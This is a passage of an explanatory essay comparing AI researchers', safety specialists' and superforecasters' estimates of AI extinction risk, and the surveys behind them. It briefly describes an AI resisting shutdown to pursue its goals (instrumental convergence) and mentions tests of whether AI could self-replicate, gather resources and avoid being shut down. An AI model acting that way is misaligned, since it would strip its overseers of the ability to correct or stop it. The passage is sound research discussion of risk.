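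Questions about timing show an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so one would expect full automation to be possible at about the same time. These inconsistencies suggest that a 5% estimate means something like "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" rather than a carefully calculated probability.

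O’Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable. She argues that they are still worth having because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even imprecise survey answers are enough to show that this is false.

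AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace replied in the FAQ in 2025 that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have left when they saw the questions about extinction.

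People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, as Grace accepts. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them gave estimates above 5% and were removed, the new median would be roughly the old 45th percentile, which Grace says was also 5%. Together with the 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject, this is strong evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure.

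The mean of 16.2% on the question about future AI advances is easier to distort. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest gave an average estimate of 50%, removing them would lower the mean to about 12%.

Grace's reply can't rule out every kind of bias. An invitation about the future of AI progress may appeal most to people who expect that future to be dramatic, whether hopeful or afraid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly suggests that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The estimates may also be biased somewhat downwards, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher ones but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond.

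The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is less protected against this problem. They offered no payment, and they analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, including those who didn't finish.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field attributes some researchers' scepticism to not knowing ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence. An AI might resist shutdown because staying on would help it achieve its other goals, but someone who has never come across this idea may assume that an off switch solves the problem.

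In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives this as the share who had heard of it, which exaggerates how obscure the term is. Some of the other experts knew a little about it or had heard the name.

The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero.

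A few safety researchers may account for much of even this modest correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, which would be ten people out of 111, but apparently only seven of them rated the statements, because their average ratings are all multiples of 1/7 (1.57, 1.86, 4.29 and so on). Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

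A rough calculation shows how much difference such a small group can make. Suppose that safety researchers are 8% of the sample and rate their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.4 points higher than everyone else on a scale from 0 to 4. Their agreement that the risks are overstated is about 1.7 points lower. Assume a standard deviation of 1.35 for familiarity, which fits the published percentages, and take Field's figure of 1.19 for agreement. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would still be

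0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19.

That accounts for most of the correlation Field found. The correlation may largely reflect that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and take its concerns seriously.

The off-switch result has the same weakness. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. If the familiar group is the 21% who knew the term at least fairly well, it has only about 20 people, three of whom agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average rating was 1.29. Without them, three out of about 13 would have agreed, or 23%. The difference between that and 41% could easily be due to chance.

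Beliefs about when AGI will arrive may also explain why some people are both unfamiliar with safety research and sceptical of it. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. People who believe that have little reason to read about how to control it. If this is why they are sceptical, rapid progress in AI might change their minds even if an explanation of instrumental convergence did not.

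Field's sceptics were not completely dismissive either. 43% of participants thought catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Field's small experiment with randomly assigned readings found no significant effect, but it is also inconclusive. Only two of the four readings argued that advanced AI poses dangers. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the other by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mainly about other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

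## Safety specialists, online communities and forecasters

### Surveys of safety specialists

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give much higher risk estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. No one gave an estimate below 5%, the median AI Impacts gets from AI researchers.

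The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, holds for leaders in the field. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they already shared a set of beliefs, so their agreement was no surprise. The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, and another put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. So the group's median for extinction caused by AI is probably lower than 25%.

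Two surveys from 2021 show how much such figures can vary. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent one to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI and several other organisations, and 44 replied. They estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30%. The other survey asked 75 safety and governance researchers about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. It also counted deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers, but the median was only 10%.

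MIRI staff account for some of the difference. They were 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey, and their median answer to Bensinger was 70%. But Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations still had a median of 26%. The answer options may have mattered too. Bensinger asked for a number, while the survey of 75 researchers offered fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal.

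### Online communities

Some online communities that have discussed AI risk for years survey their own members. Anyone who sees the link can usually take part, so keen members are probably overrepresented. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 of the blog's readers, but the findings it highlights are about subjects like long Covid and prison sentences and include no figure for AI risk.

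The 2023 census of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, had 558 responses, about three-quarters of them from people who found the link on the site itself. The most common way respondents had discovered LessWrong, at 29%, was through a Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. All or nearly all of his main series of essays had been read by 38% of respondents. Many members therefore came for something other than AI and then read a great deal by one persuasive author. If they worry more than other people, exposure to arguments may be part of the reason, but their opinions are hardly independent of each other.

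In one survey by the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, 64% of respondents prioritised causes that focus on the long-term future, such as AI risk, and 47% prioritised causes that focus on the near term. The gap was wider among highly engaged members, but it isn't clear whether the involvement or the concern came first. People may also prioritise a cause without thinking a catastrophe is likely, since someone might prioritise a 1% risk because the stakes are so high.

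### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, are much less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared them with domain experts recruited for their knowledge of particular risks. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Participants made and revised their forecasts over four stages, working together and exchanging written reasons. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

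These were the median estimates for AI. A "catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. A sample of the general public gave an estimate of 2%, which is closer to the experts' estimate. So the estimates didn't simply rise or fall with expertise.

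Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. The public's answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median was 5% when the institute asked for the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

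Neither group persuaded the other in the debate. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested in July 2023 that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough time to absorb them.

### When both sides know the same arguments

The institute had already run a project on AI alone, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading background material, forecasting and debating. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The researchers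 wanted people who disagreed strongly, which guaranteed a large gap between the groups at the start, and they wanted to see whether it would close.

The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a near-total and permanent collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

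Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain a gap this large. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also gave similar chances, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

They disagreed about what would happen next:

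- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450.

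Some of the disagreement came from more basic assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Reading more about AI won't easily settle which is the better starting point.

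Evidence from the next few years might not settle the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

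The sceptics were still worried about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low well-being within the next thousand years, while the concerned group gave 40%.

### Who has been more accurate

AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have, though both expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four were about AI's results on tests of maths, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

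Across all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were less accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast change in general, which proved correct for AI but not for hydrogen.

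More recent forecasts show a similar pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd co-founded an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk and is hardly a neutral judge, but the review includes Todd's own mistakes. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

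AI researchers have also made some very large forecasting errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

Being right about the speed of progress doesn't make someone right about extinction. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI to exist first. Then the risk is roughly the chance of powerful AI by 2100 multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Dividing each group's final estimate in the 2023 project by its chance of powerful AI gives the second number:

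- sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- concerned group: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and maths tests measure very little of that. Faster progress could also raise the 0.13% itself if it leaves less time to prepare.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. Superforecasters' estimates seem to have stayed low. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.15%, although METR had asked only for an intuitive impression.

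Waiting won't do much to show whose forecast was better either. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, someone who gave it a 0.12% chance will have given the actual outcome 99.88%, and someone who said 20% will have given it 80%. The evidence would favour the sceptic by only about 1.25 to 1.

### Whether knowledge explains insiders' estimates

Safety specialists may give high estimates because they understand something other people don't. The AI experts' better record of predicting progress gives this some support, since people who underestimate what AI will be able to do may also underestimate the danger. The best evidence against it is the 2023 project, in which superforecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates.

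Before Soares's March 2026 talk at Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much attendees had heard about AI risk and how high they thought the risk was. If exposure to the arguments steadily raised people's estimates, those who had heard the most should have started out with higher ones. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the people new to the subject may already have been unusually worried.

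After about an hour of talk and discussion, estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the subject before, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. They fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts. People with less prior exposure now tended to give higher estimates than people with more. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

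The arguments seem to have less effect on people who have heard them before, perhaps because these people have already taken the arguments into account or know the objections. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised every estimate. The researchers could match the two surveys for only 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

### Whether the worry came first

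People who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to take a job trying to prevent one. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. He moved partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed, and partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. A survey of safety specialists could now include him among the worried, although he was worried before he took the job.

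Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute for a different reason. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, had thought much less about AI, and didn't know how worried to be about it. If many people like him studied AI and became more worried, that would be much better evidence that knowledge increases worry than a survey of people who were worried before they studied it.

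Selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, because a good argument that AI is dangerous would also draw the people it convinced into safety work. Selection probably affects AI researchers too, since someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it. The typical estimate among informed people as a whole may therefore be lower than the specialists' 25% and higher than the researchers' 5%.

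### Whether the warnings are hype

Some critics think that talk of extinction mainly serves AI companies by making their products seem powerful. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures aren't backed by data and distract from what is really going on. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI products and plays down more ordinary harms. Wennerberg disagrees and thinks safety researchers are sincere.

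Hype is a poor explanation for the specialists' estimates as a whole. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, conducted before ChatGPT came out, the highest figures came from MIRI, a non-profit with no AI product to sell. The median estimate was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff, though only a handful of people answered from each. On the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about those harms.

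Some insiders who warn about AI have also made sacrifices. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger and gave up stock options in the company. His resignation is hard to explain as marketing, though one case can't show what everyone else believes.

Financial and career interests can push estimates in either direction. Employees with shares in an AI company may gain if AI's power impresses investors, but they lose if frightened governments restrict it. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the risk seriously, so a researcher who came to think it negligible might have to find another job. Researchers also face social pressure to give low numbers. In a discussion of Bensinger's results, one researcher recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in an earlier survey when respected colleagues might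 say 10%.

Sincere estimates can still be badly wrong. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. People may therefore mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert measurement when it is a personal judgement. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the sceptics' 0.12%, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered much sooner.
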